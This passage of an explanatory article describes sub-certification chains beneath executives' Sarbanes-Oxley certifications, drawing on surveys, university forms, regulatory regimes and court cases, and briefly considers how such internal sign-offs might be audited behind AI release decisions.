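# Sub-certification chains beneath a signing chief executive, and how to audit them behind AI releases

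## What does a chief executive certify, and why do managers below sign too?

A sub-certification is an internal statement that a manager signs about his or her own area and on which a more senior signer relies. The practice grew up in US public companies, whose chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify every quarterly and annual report the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The law requires only these two signatures, but before the two officers sign, a dozen or more colleagues commonly sign statements of their own. A division president might sign for the division's results, for example, and a general counsel for pending lawsuits. These tiers of statements form a sub-certification chain, also called a cascade.

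### What the two officers sign

The duty to certify comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002. Two of its sections matter here. Under Section 302, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, each signing officer certifies that:

1. he or she has reviewed the report;
2. to his or her knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact (roughly, one that would matter to a reasonable investor) and leaves out no material fact whose absence would mislead;
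3. to his or her knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results;
4. the signing officers are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them from others in the company, have evaluated them within the past 90 days, and have given their conclusions in the report;
5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud, large or small, by people with a significant role in them;
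6. the report states whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation.

In *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the release that put Section 302 into effect, the SEC said that accounts can follow generally accepted accounting principles and still fail the "fairly presents" standard if the report as a whole gives investors a materially inaccurate or incomplete picture. The SEC also fixed the wording of the certification, so officers may not change even a trivial phrase, and barred them from having someone else sign under a power of attorney.

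Section 906, codified in the criminal title of the U.S. Code, requires the same two officers to sign a second, shorter certificate. In it, they state that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these standards faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so willfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. Both offences require knowledge, so an officer who unknowingly certifies a false report commits neither.

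Companies at first handled the Section 906 certification inconsistently, and some sent it to the SEC as private correspondence. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003) ended this by requiring companies to attach both the Section 302 and Section 906 certifications to their reports as exhibits. It also revised the wording of the Section 302 certification.

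Section 302 has no penalty clause of its own, but Section 3 of the U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) treats any breach of the Act, or of the SEC's rules under it, as a breach of the 1934 Act, with the same penalties. The SEC explained that an officer who certifies falsely risks an SEC action over the defective report, and fraud claims from the SEC and private investors. Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must also pay back their bonuses and their profits on company stock for the 12 months after the faulty report came out. The section has no wording that limits this to their own misconduct.

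### Why Congress wanted personal signatures

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after keeping large debts out of its published accounts. The Senate Banking Committee held ten hearings over the following months. Its report on the resulting bill, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), quotes Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, on the "growing doubt about whether audited financial statements are believable." Sarah Teslik, who ran an association of large shareholders, wanted chief executives, audit committee members and outside auditors all to sign the accounts as true and accurate. On March 7, 2002, President George W. Bush had proposed a narrower requirement that chief executives personally attest each quarter that the company had fairly disclosed the information they knew of that a reasonable investor would need.

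The committee largely adopted the President's version and added the chief financial officer, on the grounds that management "should be held responsible for the financial representations of their companies." It approved the bill 17 to 4 on June 18. A week later WorldCom, a telephone company, announced that it had misstated its costs by billions of dollars, and the Act became law before the end of July.

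Officers could already be held liable for false reports, as the SEC noted in its release, both as signatories and under the general rules against fraud. Personal certification was meant to remove the excuse of not knowing. Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman, argued in June 2002 that a chief executive should not be able to say he had been flying too high to notice particular disclosures. In an internal memorandum of August 16, 2002, recommending the rule to the commissioners, SEC staff predicted that executives would become more involved in preparing reports and that this would help restore investors' confidence.

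That summer the SEC also demanded one-off sworn statements about past reports from the top two officers of the largest US companies, 947 in all. According to a news notice, *SEC staff completes processing of CEO, CFO statements*, executives at 16 companies did not certify, and instead filed explanations or used different wording. The count doesn't show whether the executives who did certify had checked anything first.

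Zito (2020), in *SOX302 Certifications*, wrote that senior managers "universally reviled" the certifications and the accompanying internal control report, especially at smaller companies with little money for paperwork. Zito also wrote that many people saw the Act as a hasty and expensive reaction to scandal.

### How a duty to be told became a demand for signatures

The sub-certification chain originates in a clause of Section 302, which requires the signing officers to certify that they have designed controls to ensure that material information "is made known to such officers by others within those entities." An officer who signs is therefore certifying that other people will pass on what they know.

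The SEC expanded this phrase into a wider obligation, which it called "disclosure controls and procedures". These are a company's arrangements for recording, processing, summarizing and reporting, on time, everything it must disclose, and for getting that information to management, particularly the two signing officers, early enough for them to decide what to disclose. The SEC chose a new term because "internal controls" already had a settled meaning, limited to financial reporting and the protection of assets, and it believed Congress wanted officers to answer for non-financial information as well. Such information includes a regulatory threat to a factory, even if the accounts have no figure for it yet. The SEC can act against a company whose procedures are inadequate even if its published reports contain no flaw.

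An officer certifies the accuracy of the report only to the extent of his knowledge, but the statement about controls has no such limit. A chief executive who never heard about a problem may therefore have been truthful about what he knew and still have certified a system that failed to bring the problem to his attention. The SEC staff added that the wording about knowledge did not change an officer's existing duty to make inquiries.

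The SEC prescribed no particular process for meeting this obligation and expected each company to develop one that suited its business. It recommended a disclosure committee, a group of managers that judges what is material and what the company must disclose, and reports to the signing officers. No law requires such a committee, but the accounting firm EY reported that 96 percent of public companies in a 2024 survey had one.

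After the rule came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray advised clients that the chief executive and chief financial officer should write to everyone with a direct role in preparing the report. Each recipient would review the report and the methods they had used to gather and verify information, then come to a meeting ready to discuss them. This procedure involved no signatures, but an officer who faces prison for knowingly certifying a false report has an obvious reason to want colleagues' assurances in writing. Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require those written assurances, and as late as 2022 the SEC had issued no substantive guidance on them.

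### How common the practice is

Sub-certification spread quickly. In 2003 the Association for Financial Professionals surveyed 555 treasury and finance officials. More than two-thirds had to certify information they provided, most often account balances and specific disclosures, according to *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) on the accounting news site IAS Plus. Some worked for private companies. The survey counted people, so it doesn't show what share of companies required sub-certification. The requirement seems to have reached well down the finance department. PLANSPONSOR's *Companies Asking Financial Professionals to 'Subcertify' Financial Data* lists job titles from treasurer to cash manager and notes that some also had to vouch for compliance with the company's code of conduct.

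Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, reported a later survey of about 100 companies by the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers. Chains most commonly had 11 to 20 signers for each report, at 24 percent of companies, while 19 percent of companies had more than 50.

The most recent figure for adoption comes from EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026). EY and the Society surveyed 102 companies in November and December 2025, and 92 percent routinely required at least one employee to sub-certify each quarter. A quarter of the companies had 51 or more signers. Every respondent belonged to the Society, whose members work in corporate governance, and the smallest listed companies did not take part. The 92 percent is good evidence that the practice is normal among companies of this kind, but it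 is not an estimate for all US public companies, where the share could well be lower.

### Information or insurance

People who favour the chain argue that a chief executive with forty subsidiaries cannot know that a large customer of one of them has stopped paying. Somebody in the subsidiary does know, but it may never have occurred to that person that the annual report should mention it. A sub-certification requires a named person to answer the question at a fixed point in each quarter. The signer then has a reason to look before answering, and a place to report an exception, meaning a problem, a doubt or a missing item. Silence is also harder to excuse, because a manager who signs a clean form despite a known problem has made a false statement rather than merely kept quiet. On this account, the chain does what Section 302 describes by making information known to the officers "by others."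 Jim Kaitz, president of the Association for Financial Professionals, took this view of the 2003 survey in PLANSPONSOR, linking greater accountability to more honest and accurate reports.

Sceptics start from the word "knowing" in Section 906, which makes the crime depend on what the officer knew. Sub-certifications that report no problems are evidence of what people told the officer, whether or not anyone below checked anything. The officer may even be more comfortable with such forms, since an exception would supply the knowledge that makes signing dangerous. The manager below takes on risk by signing, because his employer can later hold the form against him, often about work for which his superiors set the budget and the deadline. Refusing to sign is risky too. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a lawyers' guide to the certifications, grants that sub-certifications may be a practical necessity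 in a large or complex business, but warns of a company in which the buck stops somewhere else or "no one knows where it stops." According to Compliance Week, a trade publication, companies wanted both to instil a "culture of compliance" and to let their top officers "breathe a little easier."

The law weakens the sceptics' case. Signatures from subordinates do not satisfy an executive's duty of inquiry, and they are no defence against a charge that the controls were badly designed. Section 304 also makes no exception for an officer whose subordinates all signed.

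Both accounts can be true of the same document, but they differ on what happens to bad news. EY's findings on this are suggestive. Many companies said that their process had never, or only infrequently, identified an area of concern. That fits a ritual in which people sign whatever arrives, but it also fits a company where the prospect of signing leads managers to fix problems beforehand. One respondent did say that the process can prompt conversations and edits to draft disclosures even when no formal concern emerges. The list of signers is harder to reconcile with the view that the chain carries local knowledge upward. Senior vice presidents sign at 66 percent of companies and ordinary managers at 9 percent, so many signers must themselves depend on what others tell them. However, half of the companies do collect signatures from control owners, the people responsible for particular checks.

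### Why the question arises for AI releases

Senior people who make an AI developer's release decision, the choice to make a model available inside or outside the company, are in much the same position as the signing officers. They can seldom repeat the work of the colleagues who measured the model's dangerous capabilities, tested its safeguards or secured it against theft, so an obvious step is to ask each of them for a signed statement. Developers also publish safety frameworks, documents on how they assess and limit severe risks, and an auditor checking whether a developer kept to its framework may find many such internal attestations on file. Sarbanes-Oxley does not settle how far the auditor can rely on them, because its certifications concern reports to investors. Existing financial sub-certifications rarely cover AI either. EY found that 3 percent of companies ask sub-certifiers whether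 they used AI in preparing disclosures, and that is a different question from whether a model is safe to release. Most of the evidence on layered signatures comes from financial reporting and banking, so applying it to AI is an inference. People who test AI models are still working out what a passing result should mean, without the decades accountants have had to agree on what counts as a material error.

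## How does a chain of sub-certifications work?

Companies build their sub-certification chains differently, but most follow a similar order each quarter. They start by dividing the report among the people responsible for its parts and end with the two officers' certifications.

### One quarter from start to finish

A large company whose quarter ends on March 31 has 40 days to file its quarterly report, so everyone has to finish by May 10. The controller, who runs the accounting department, usually manages the process. In EY's survey, the controller or chief accounting officer managed it at 57 percent of companies and the corporate secretary at 22 percent.

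The controller's staff divide the draft report into parts and assign each part to an owner. The treasurer might take the note on debt, and the general counsel the section on lawsuits. Staff can reuse most of last quarter's list, but a new kind of risk may then have no owner. The law firm BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023) advises companies to make fresh inquiries about every item the SEC requires, rather than mark up last year's form.

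Questionnaires go out in April. About 79 percent of the companies in EY's survey send them after the period ends, so that signers can report problems that surface while the accountants close the books. Most companies give signers two weeks or less to reply, and many give them less than one.

Each manager then has to find out whether the statements on the form are true. A careful manager compares the ledger with the contracts, questions the people who negotiated them, and checks what became of last quarter's exceptions. The person who receives a form with no exceptions can't tell from it whether the manager made these checks or signed at once.

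In a chain with several tiers, senior managers read the forms from below before completing their own. How much detail they pass on depends on each organization's rules. Under the University of Colorado's *Fiscal Certification Statement*, an annual form for officers and their financial managers, an officer attaches every statement received from below. According to the University of Michigan's *Annual Unit Internal Control Certification Process*, the heads of 48 units certify each September, and the governing board's finance committee gets a summary in November.

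The disclosure committee reviews any exceptions that remain unresolved. It can ask for more evidence, change the draft report, or decide that a matter is too small to disclose. Many companies do not follow this order. EY found that 44 percent ran sub-certification separately from the disclosure committee, while 38 percent gave the committee a summary or a detailed compilation of the answers. At 26 percent, managers did not have to return their forms before the committee met, so the committee could meet before receiving exceptions it needed to resolve.

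BCLP advises that, before signing, the chief executive and chief financial officer read the report and meet the disclosure committee to review the steps taken, any problems and how the committee resolved them. They should then meet the board's audit committee for the same purpose. Days or weeks may pass between a manager's signature and the filing, so BCLP also recommends a last check that nothing material has changed. The University of Colorado deals with this gap by telling signers to contact the campus controller if they discover an exception before December 1.

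### What managers sign

Companies rarely publish their forms, but several US public universities use similar ones and post them online. Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply to these universities, though Michigan says it borrowed the practice from the Act. The University of Missouri's *Financial Sub-Certification* has 17 statements. Signers confirm, among other things, that they have recorded all transactions in their areas properly, that they know of no undisclosed fraud, and that they have reconciled every asset and liability account at year-end.

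On their forms, companies more often ask signers for general confirmations than ask questions that might bring out new information. In EY's survey, 85 percent of companies had signers acknowledge compliance with internal controls and 82 percent with the rules that applied to their departments, while 58 percent asked about events after the end of the period and 49 percent about undisclosed problems with suppliers, customers or partners.

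A form can contain three kinds of statements: statements of fact, statements of what the signer believes or knows, and statements that the signer followed a procedure. The difference matters when someone later checks whether a signer told the truth.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would make it false | How someone else could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The unit spent no more than its approved budget (University of Colorado) | The unit overspent without approval | Compare the ledger with the budget |
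| Belief | The signer thinks the allowance for bad debts is adequate (University of Missouri) | The signer did not think so | Look for signs that the signer had doubts or had no basis for a view |
| Knowledge | The signer knows of no unreported fraud (University of Colorado) | The signer knew of one | Find out which reports reached the signer |
| Procedure | The unit has compared its controls with a standard list (University of Michigan) | Nobody made the comparison | Ask to see the completed list |

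A form's opening words can move a statement from one row to another. The University of Missouri puts "to the best of our knowledge and belief" before all 17 statements, so even a statement about the ledger becomes one about what the signers think, and a manager who has never opened the ledger might sign it honestly.

US courts have read executives' own certifications in a similar way. In August 2023 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a suit by investors against an insurer that had restated its accounts. BCLP reports that the court treated the officers' Section 302 certifications as opinions, partly because the officers had certified on the basis of their knowledge. The investors lost on this point because they had not adequately alleged that the officers disbelieved what they signed or had failed to make meaningful inquiries.

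Michigan relies more on statements about procedure. The University of Michigan's *FY2025 Certification of Financial Results and Internal Controls* (2025), a draft form, lets deans and directors answer "yes", "partially" or "no" to most items, but they must explain any answer other than "yes". On internal controls, "yes" means the unit has compared its controls with the standard list and has the proper ones in place, while "partially" means it has made the comparison but is still closing gaps.

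Answers like these are easy to check, but they may be weak evidence of the outcome. For example, a dean can answer "yes" on data protection if the unit promotes awareness or provides education at least once a year, even if its staff protect data poorly.

Practitioners generally prefer specific statements. FindLaw suggests that a sub-certification may be more useful if the signer affirms particular facts or business practices instead of a general conclusion. Lynn points out in *One More Anniversary* (2022) that specific wording also gives the executives more protection against a charge of knowingly certifying a false report.

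### A doubtful contract

A hypothetical company that makes hospital scanners has eight divisions with five managers each. These 40 managers sign forms for the eight division heads, who sign forms for the chief executive and chief financial officer. The company's revenue for the quarter is $800 million, with $100 million from each division.

One of the 40 managers handles sales contracts. In March her division recorded a $6 million sale to a group of hospitals. A salesman has since told her that he promised the customer it could return the scanners until the end of June. The signed contract doesn't mention any such promise. If it binds the company, the company may have recorded the revenue too early. She reports an exception:

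"We recorded a $6 million sale in March. The salesman says he promised a right of return until June 30. I have found nothing in writing and cannot confirm that the revenue belongs in this quarter."

The other 39 managers sign clean forms.

Her division head is the first person who can resolve the exception. He can read the salesman's emails and ask the company's lawyers to contact the customer. If the customer confirms in writing that it has no right of return, the sale stands. If the promise is real, the accountants correct the figures before anyone outside the company sees them. Either way, he should report the exception and its outcome, because the disclosure committee may know of a similar promise in another division, and two such promises might point to a sales practice that neither division head could see alone.

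But suppose the customer has not replied and the form is due tomorrow. The division head writes, "One customer contract under review. No material impact expected." He may believe this, but he has left out the amount, the promise and the manager's statement that she could not confirm the revenue. The controller's staff then report to the disclosure committee that seven divisions had no exceptions and one had a contract under review. The committee has little reason to ask for more, and the chief executive may hear nothing about it.

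The exception can also disappear altogether. The sale is 6 percent of the division's revenue but only 0.75 percent of the company's. A division head who measures it against the company's revenue may decide that it is immaterial and sign a clean form. If all eight division heads did the same with contracts of this size, the company could have $48 million of doubtful revenue, or 6 percent of its total, with no exception on any form above the first tier.

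The University of Colorado guards against this by having signers judge materiality against the revenue or expenses of their own area. FindLaw notes that, under SEC staff guidance, even a numerically small error can be material because of its nature.

An exception can drop out of the chain even if nobody judges it unimportant. Several statements on the Colorado form leave out concerns that the signer has already communicated to the appropriate officer, which saves people from reporting the same thing twice. Under such wording, the contracts manager could have emailed her warning to her division head in March and signed a clean form in April, leaving the warning only in his inbox.

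Something similar happened at Tesoro, an oil refiner later renamed Andeavor. A vice president named Wallace looked into the company's financial performance and concluded that Tesoro was wrongly booking taxes as revenue in some internal reports. He took his concerns to his supervisor on February 8, 2010, according to Proskauer's *Fifth Circuit affirms summary judgment on SOX whistleblower claim*. In early 2010 he also signed a sub-certification saying that he knew of no reason why the officers could not certify the 2009 annual report (Fifth Circuit, 2019).

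The appeals court held that Wallace had no objectively reasonable basis for thinking that the company was misreporting revenue to the SEC. It added that a sub-certifier with his accounting experience should have investigated further. The case shows that a manager can submit a clean form soon after voicing doubts, and that anyone who read only the form would miss those doubts. Given the court's holding, it is not an example of a false report slipping through.

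### Choices that practitioners dispute

Companies differ most visibly on how far down the signatures should go. In EY's survey, 13 percent of companies had ten signers or fewer, while others had more than 50. A deep chain reaches people who know the facts firsthand, like the contracts manager, but it also adds more forms to read and more people who could soften an exception. The University of Michigan lets its units decide. Some units, mostly larger ones, collect sub-certifications from their departments so that the dean or director can certify the whole unit with more confidence.

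Seniority is a poor guide to who knows what. In 37 percent of EY's companies, the choice of signers varies or does not depend strictly on seniority. Internal auditors sign at 59 percent of EY's companies. They can report what their own tests found, but a company that also wants them to review the chain should consider whether they can be impartial after signing one of its forms.

Morrison found that some sub-certifiers sign for the whole report and others only for their own area. A general counsel who reads everything might notice that a division's sales figures ignore a lawsuit over the same product, but a treasurer who signs for the tax note adds little if he knows nothing about tax. FindLaw would limit each form to the signer's personal knowledge and responsibilities, and BCLP says a form should not merely repeat the wording of the executives' certification.

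Most companies have not followed the advice to tailor their forms. In Morrison's survey, just over 48 percent used a single version, and in EY's survey eight years later, 68 percent used the same questions for everyone. The samples differ, so these figures do not prove a trend. A standard form lets the controller compare answers across divisions and gives managers less room to negotiate softer wording. Many of the companies in EY's survey that tailor their forms keep a common core and add a few questions for particular roles.

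Timing involves a similar trade-off. Forms sent after the quarter ends can cover events up to the close, but they leave little time to act on an exception. In Strano's *From SOX Burden to Strategic Value*, a Deloitte executive argues that inconsistent sub-certifications push pressure towards the end of the cycle. Strano recommends a fixed checkpoint at which a committee drawn from several departments can pause the process and deal with exceptions early. A company could also ask about known problems during the quarter and about new ones after it. In the scanner company, the contracts manager could then have raised the salesman's promise as soon as she heard of it, giving the division head weeks to reach the customer.

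#### What must stand behind a signature

Companies also have to decide what evidence a manager should supply. BCLP recommends a file with supporting documents for every statement in the report. At the scanner company, the file would include the contract, proof of delivery and any correspondence about returns. A reviewer could then check the manager's conclusion without relying on her word.

Such a file takes time to assemble, and opponents in a lawsuit might obtain it as evidence. The same BCLP guide advises companies to consider whether and how to record the way they resolved warning signs, because even deleted emails can come out in litigation. That caution is understandable from a defence lawyer, but a company that keeps no record of how it settled the contracts manager's exception can't later show that anyone settled it properly.

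The University of Michigan requires its units to keep evidence of the completed comparison of their controls, including what they did about any gaps, but they send the central office only the signed form. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but it works only if someone occasionally asks to see the evidence.

#### When someone will not sign

Signers in a chain need a way to object. The University of Colorado form has a section for exceptions, where signers must write "none" if they have nothing to report. The University of Missouri form has no such section, and four people of different ranks, from an associate director up to the chancellor, sign the same sheet. An associate director who doubts one of the 17 statements has to persuade the other three to change it, add a note by hand, or withhold a signature that everyone expects.

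Lynn urges companies to plan for refusals. Many seem to rely on persuasion when a form is missing. In EY's survey, 74 percent followed up informally with a person who missed the deadline, and 14 percent automatically referred the matter to the next management level. An informal call is sensible if the manager has been on holiday, but if the manager is holding back because of a doubt, the call may produce a signature and leave no record of the doubt. About a third of companies had no formal process for examining the concerns that signers did raise.

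The University of Texas at San Antonio has a firmer rule in its *Fiscal Management Sub-Certification*. When a department manager does not complete the form, the university notifies the relevant vice president, the chief audit executive and two senior finance officials. This makes it difficult for one superior to hide a refusal, but it may also make managers more afraid of retaliation for refusing. A company that adopts this rule should distinguish a manager who forgot the form from one who objected to it, and let the one who objected explain why in writing.

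#### When signing becomes pro forma

Lynn also asks companies whether their signers take the necessary steps or treat the form as a formality. A clean form looks the same in both cases, but some conditions make carelessness more likely. Only 3 percent of the companies in EY's survey gave sub-certifiers mandatory, recurring training. A manager who gets a general form due in a few days, and who has never seen anyone act on an exception, has little reason to spend much time on it.

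A controller can look for signs that managers are signing without checking. Managers may return long questionnaires within minutes, or copy the same comment from one quarter to the next. A division may report no exceptions for years and then have to correct its accounts. None of these signs proves that a signer did no checking, but each is a reason to ask for the evidence behind a form.

At UTSA, the controller analyses a report on the responses to decide who needs training, and the university may also recommend a quality assurance review for some department managers. These reviews would be more useful if they sometimes covered managers who reported no problems. If only managers who report problems are reviewed, the others have a reason not to report theirs.

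### Corporate integrity agreements in health care

Companies choose most of these features themselves, but in some industries a regulator sets them. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) negotiates corporate integrity agreements with health-care providers that settle federal investigations into false claims. According to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements*, the provider accepts obligations, typically for five years, and OIG agrees not to seek its exclusion from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programs. Exclusion could put many providers out of business, so OIG has considerable power over the terms.

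One common term is a management certification, and the agreement specifies who must sign it. An April 2026 agreement with Modern Nuclear Inc., published by HHS OIG (2026), requires signatures from the president, the chief executive and anyone else OIG selects. HHS OIG's *Family Health Care Associates Corporate Integrity Agreement* requires them from the managing member, the director of operations and, again, anyone else OIG selects. OIG can therefore add a manager if it has concerns about that manager's department.

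Conference slides from the Health Care Compliance Association (HCCA) give the standard wording for department managers. Managers state that they have had training on their department's compliance requirements, understand them, and have taken steps to promote compliance. They also state that, to the best of their knowledge, the department complies with federal program requirements and with the agreement. An outsider could check the statements about training and steps taken, but the most important statement, that the department complies, is limited to what the manager knows.

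The agreements compensate for this in two ways, as the clauses collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Management Certifications Clause in Contracts* show. First, a manager who cannot certify must explain why in writing, so there is a record of the refusal. A corporate chain that relies on informal follow-up may leave no such record. Second, Progenity, a genetic testing company, had 90 days to set up a written process for its certifiers, covering matters such as the reports they must review, the assessments they must complete and the sub-certifications they must obtain before signing. An auditor can compare what a certifier did with what the process required, which is much harder when the form is the only document.

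Kusserow (2016), a former HHS inspector general, reported in *Physician Practices That Sign Corporate Integrity Agreements Must Certify, Certify, Certify…* that recent agreements with physician practices set a penalty of $50,000 for each false certification. He also noted that OIG was demanding more certifications, both from the practices and from the independent review organizations that check their work.

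Evidence that the signatures improve compliance is thin. OIG does punish providers that break their agreements. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement* records that in November 2015 OIG excluded a physical therapist, Todd Roberts, and his practice for six years for a material breach. The practice's outside reviewer played an important part in that case, and OIG's account of the breach starts with what the reviewer identified in the first reporting period. Another entry cites failures to train staff, screen employees and file a report on time. These cases do not show whether managers who had to certify ran their departments any better.

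### New York's cybersecurity certification

New York's cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, requires certifications from banks, insurers, money transmitters and other businesses that the New York State Department of Financial Services licenses, even if they have done nothing wrong. The department's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) overhauled the certification.

According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the original version required a senior officer to attest to having reviewed documents, reports, certifications and opinions from employees, outside vendors and others, as necessary. A bank could therefore satisfy much of the requirement with sub-certifications.

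The current rule puts more weight on evidence. By April 15 each year, a firm must either certify that it materially complied with the rule in the previous calendar year or acknowledge in writing that it did not. According to a summary by Big I New York, an insurance agents' association, a certification must rest on data and documentation sufficient to determine and demonstrate material compliance. Internal certifications can form part of that documentation, but a signature from a department head who kept no records would be weak evidence of compliance. The firm must keep the supporting documents for five years, whether it files a certification or an acknowledgment.

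The rule, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *500.17(b)(2)*, requires two signatures, one from the highest-ranking executive and one from the chief information security officer (CISO), or from the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity if the firm has no CISO. BakerHostetler's *Are you ready for it* quotes the department as saying it wants both to have "active involvement with cybersecurity compliance." The CISO has the technical knowledge and the chief executive controls the budget, so a CISO who lacked money for a required safeguard can decline to certify, and the chief executive will have to deal with the objection before the deadline.

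In a small firm, the second signature may not provide a second opinion. Most members of Big I New York have no CISO, and the group's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed* tells them that if the same person runs the agency and its cybersecurity program, that person signs in both spaces.

The rule's most distinctive feature is the acknowledgment, in which a firm must identify the requirements it did not meet, describe the shortfall, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has been fixed. The firm can thus meet its filing duty without claiming to comply. Sarbanes-Oxley gives signing officers no comparable second form, although they can report in the filing that their controls were ineffective. At the scanner company, a division head who had an official form for unresolved problems might feel less pressure to describe the doubtful sale as a routine review.

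Choosing between the two forms still takes judgment. According to JD Supra's *New York raises the bar again*, the department accepted that a firm which had violated the rule might still be able to certify material compliance. A firm can therefore file a clean certificate without having met every requirement all year, and a reader has to check the supporting records for lesser violations.

It is too early to judge the results. The last requirements, which include multi-factor authentication and an inventory of information systems, took effect on November 1, 2025, according to the compliance vendor ComplianceForge. The filing due in April 2027 will be the first to cover a full year under the complete rule. The share of firms that file acknowledgments would be a useful measure, especially if the department compared it with what its examiners find. If examiners regularly found serious gaps at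 firms that had certified, the acknowledgment form would not be getting firms to report their problems.

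## Who is held responsible when a certified statement proves false?

A chief executive who has certified a false report can cite his subordinates' sub-certifications in his defense. How much they help depends on the applicable law, and often on whether he had reason to doubt what his subordinates told him.

### When a chief executive can rely on others

The Ninth Circuit's *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016) concerned Basin Water, a maker of water treatment units that had to correct its accounts for 2006 and 2007. The SEC sued the former chief executive, Peter Jensen, and the former chief financial officer, Thomas Tekulve, alleging that they inflated revenue and certified false reports. One disputed sale resembles the hypothetical scanner contract. The buyer, Thermax, emailed Jensen that its order for two units depended on its winning an order from a Venezuelan oil company.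 Thermax's representative testified that Jensen accepted this condition by telephone, while Jensen testified that he refused it. Basin recorded $642,000 of revenue from the sale.

The district judge threw out the claim over the certifications before trial. In his view, the SEC's rule required officers to sign a certification but gave the SEC no claim against an officer who signed a false one. The appeals court reversed, holding that a duty to certify includes a duty to be truthful, and that an officer may not sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate." The judges relied partly on the dictionary, reasoning that nobody can certify a fact they don't know.

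An officer therefore can't sign without a sufficient basis for the certification. But the court did not say what counts as sufficient, so it remains open whether a set of clean sub-certifications would be enough. It also declined to decide how culpable the officer must be. Judge Bea, who agreed with the outcome, would have required the SEC to show that the officer knew the certification was false or was at least reckless. He complained that the majority's rule was vague enough to "virtually guarantee another appeal." The majority replied that the parties had not argued the point, and noted that another appeals court had found no such requirement in a related rule.

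The district judge, sitting without a jury, had found for both men on every remaining count. The appeals court sent the case back because the SEC was entitled to a jury, so its decision does not establish that either man did anything wrong.

The court was more definite about bonuses, holding that Section 304 reaches a chief executive's pay even if the chief executive had no part in the misconduct behind a correction. An earlier House bill would have reached only officers and directors who had themselves engaged in misconduct, and the judges inferred that Congress had chosen not to impose that limit. Bea would have counted as misconduct any employee's deliberate breach of a law or accounting standard while acting within the scope of the job. On his reading, a salesman who deliberately hid a right of return could cost the chief executive a year's bonus if the company later had to restate its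 accounts.

#### Warning signs

Investors who sue for fraud have a harder task because they must allege specific facts that strongly suggest scienter, a guilty state of mind. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Garfield v. NDC Health Corporation* (2006), a pension fund argued that the executives' signatures on their certifications were evidence of scienter. The court rejected this argument because it would make every accounting error at a listed company evidence of fraud. It held that a certification is evidence of scienter only if the signer was severely reckless, meaning he should have suspected a misstatement because of "glaring accounting irregularities or other 'red flags.'" According to Zito, the Fifth Circuit also refused to treat a certification alone as enough.

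The facts of *Garfield* show how serious a red flag has to be. The fund alleged that the company had pushed excess stock onto resellers to bring sales forward. Unpaid bills in one unit had grown from $200,000 to almost $11 million in about 18 months, and in one quarter the company raised its allowance for bad debts by $4.26 million, nearly seven times the average for the previous three quarters. The court called these numbers "somewhat alarming" but noted that they did not appear to be untrue. The fund also alleged that two executives had discussed the problem at monthly meetings, but it could not say who had said what to whom. The fund lost. By then the company had announced that it would restate its accounts, but the fund had appealed instead of adding the restatement to its complaint.

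A sub-certification chain could supply what that complaint lacked, because an exception that reaches the chief executive is a dated warning from a named person about a particular figure. Forms that list no exceptions protect him only as long as no warning reaches him by another route.

A fraud suit can also fail when the people who knew of the fraud were not responsible for the company's statements. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Tupperware because the lower-level officials who allegedly knew of a fraudulent sales scheme were not "responsible for" the statements of the chief executive or chief financial officer, according to Carlton Fields' *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Class Action*. A sub-certification might help investors overcome this obstacle, since it links the official who knew to the report that the chief executive signed.

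The value of clean forms to a chief executive varies with the fault that each law requires:

| What the officer faces | Fault required | What clean sub-certifications are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Prison or a fine under Section 906 | Knowledge that the report falls short | Good evidence that he did not know, unless something else shows that he did |
| A fraud suit by investors or the SEC | Knowledge or severe recklessness | Helpful if there were no red flags |
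| An SEC suit for false certification | No sufficient basis for signing; the Ninth Circuit left the required state of mind open | Possibly part of a sufficient basis |
| An SEC action for a negligent misstatement | Carelessness | Helpful only if it was reasonable to rely on them |
| Loss of bonus and stock profits under Section 304 | None on his part | Nothing |

### Wells Fargo's cross-sell metric

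At Wells Fargo, a large US bank, the SEC pursued both the executive who signed the sub-certifications and the chief executive who relied on them.

For years the bank told investors about its "cross-sell metric", the average number of its products each retail household had. It presented the metric as a sign that customers needed and used the products they had, and as an indicator of future revenue. The Community Bank, its branch banking business, sold these products and brought in more than half of the company's revenue. Carrie Tolstedt ran the Community Bank from 2007 to 2016 and for most of that time reported directly to the chief executive, John Stumpf.

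According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2020) against Tolstedt, the Community Bank set sales goals so high that employees cheated to meet them. They forged signatures to open accounts and changed customers' phone numbers to keep them from finding out. They also sold customers duplicate accounts that were genuine but useless. All these accounts counted towards the metric until the bank closed them, and an unused debit card could count for up to four years. Each year's goals started from the previous year's sales, including the fake ones, so the pressure to cheat grew. The SEC alleged that Tolstedt sometimes approved delays in removing unused accounts to soften the effect on the published figure.

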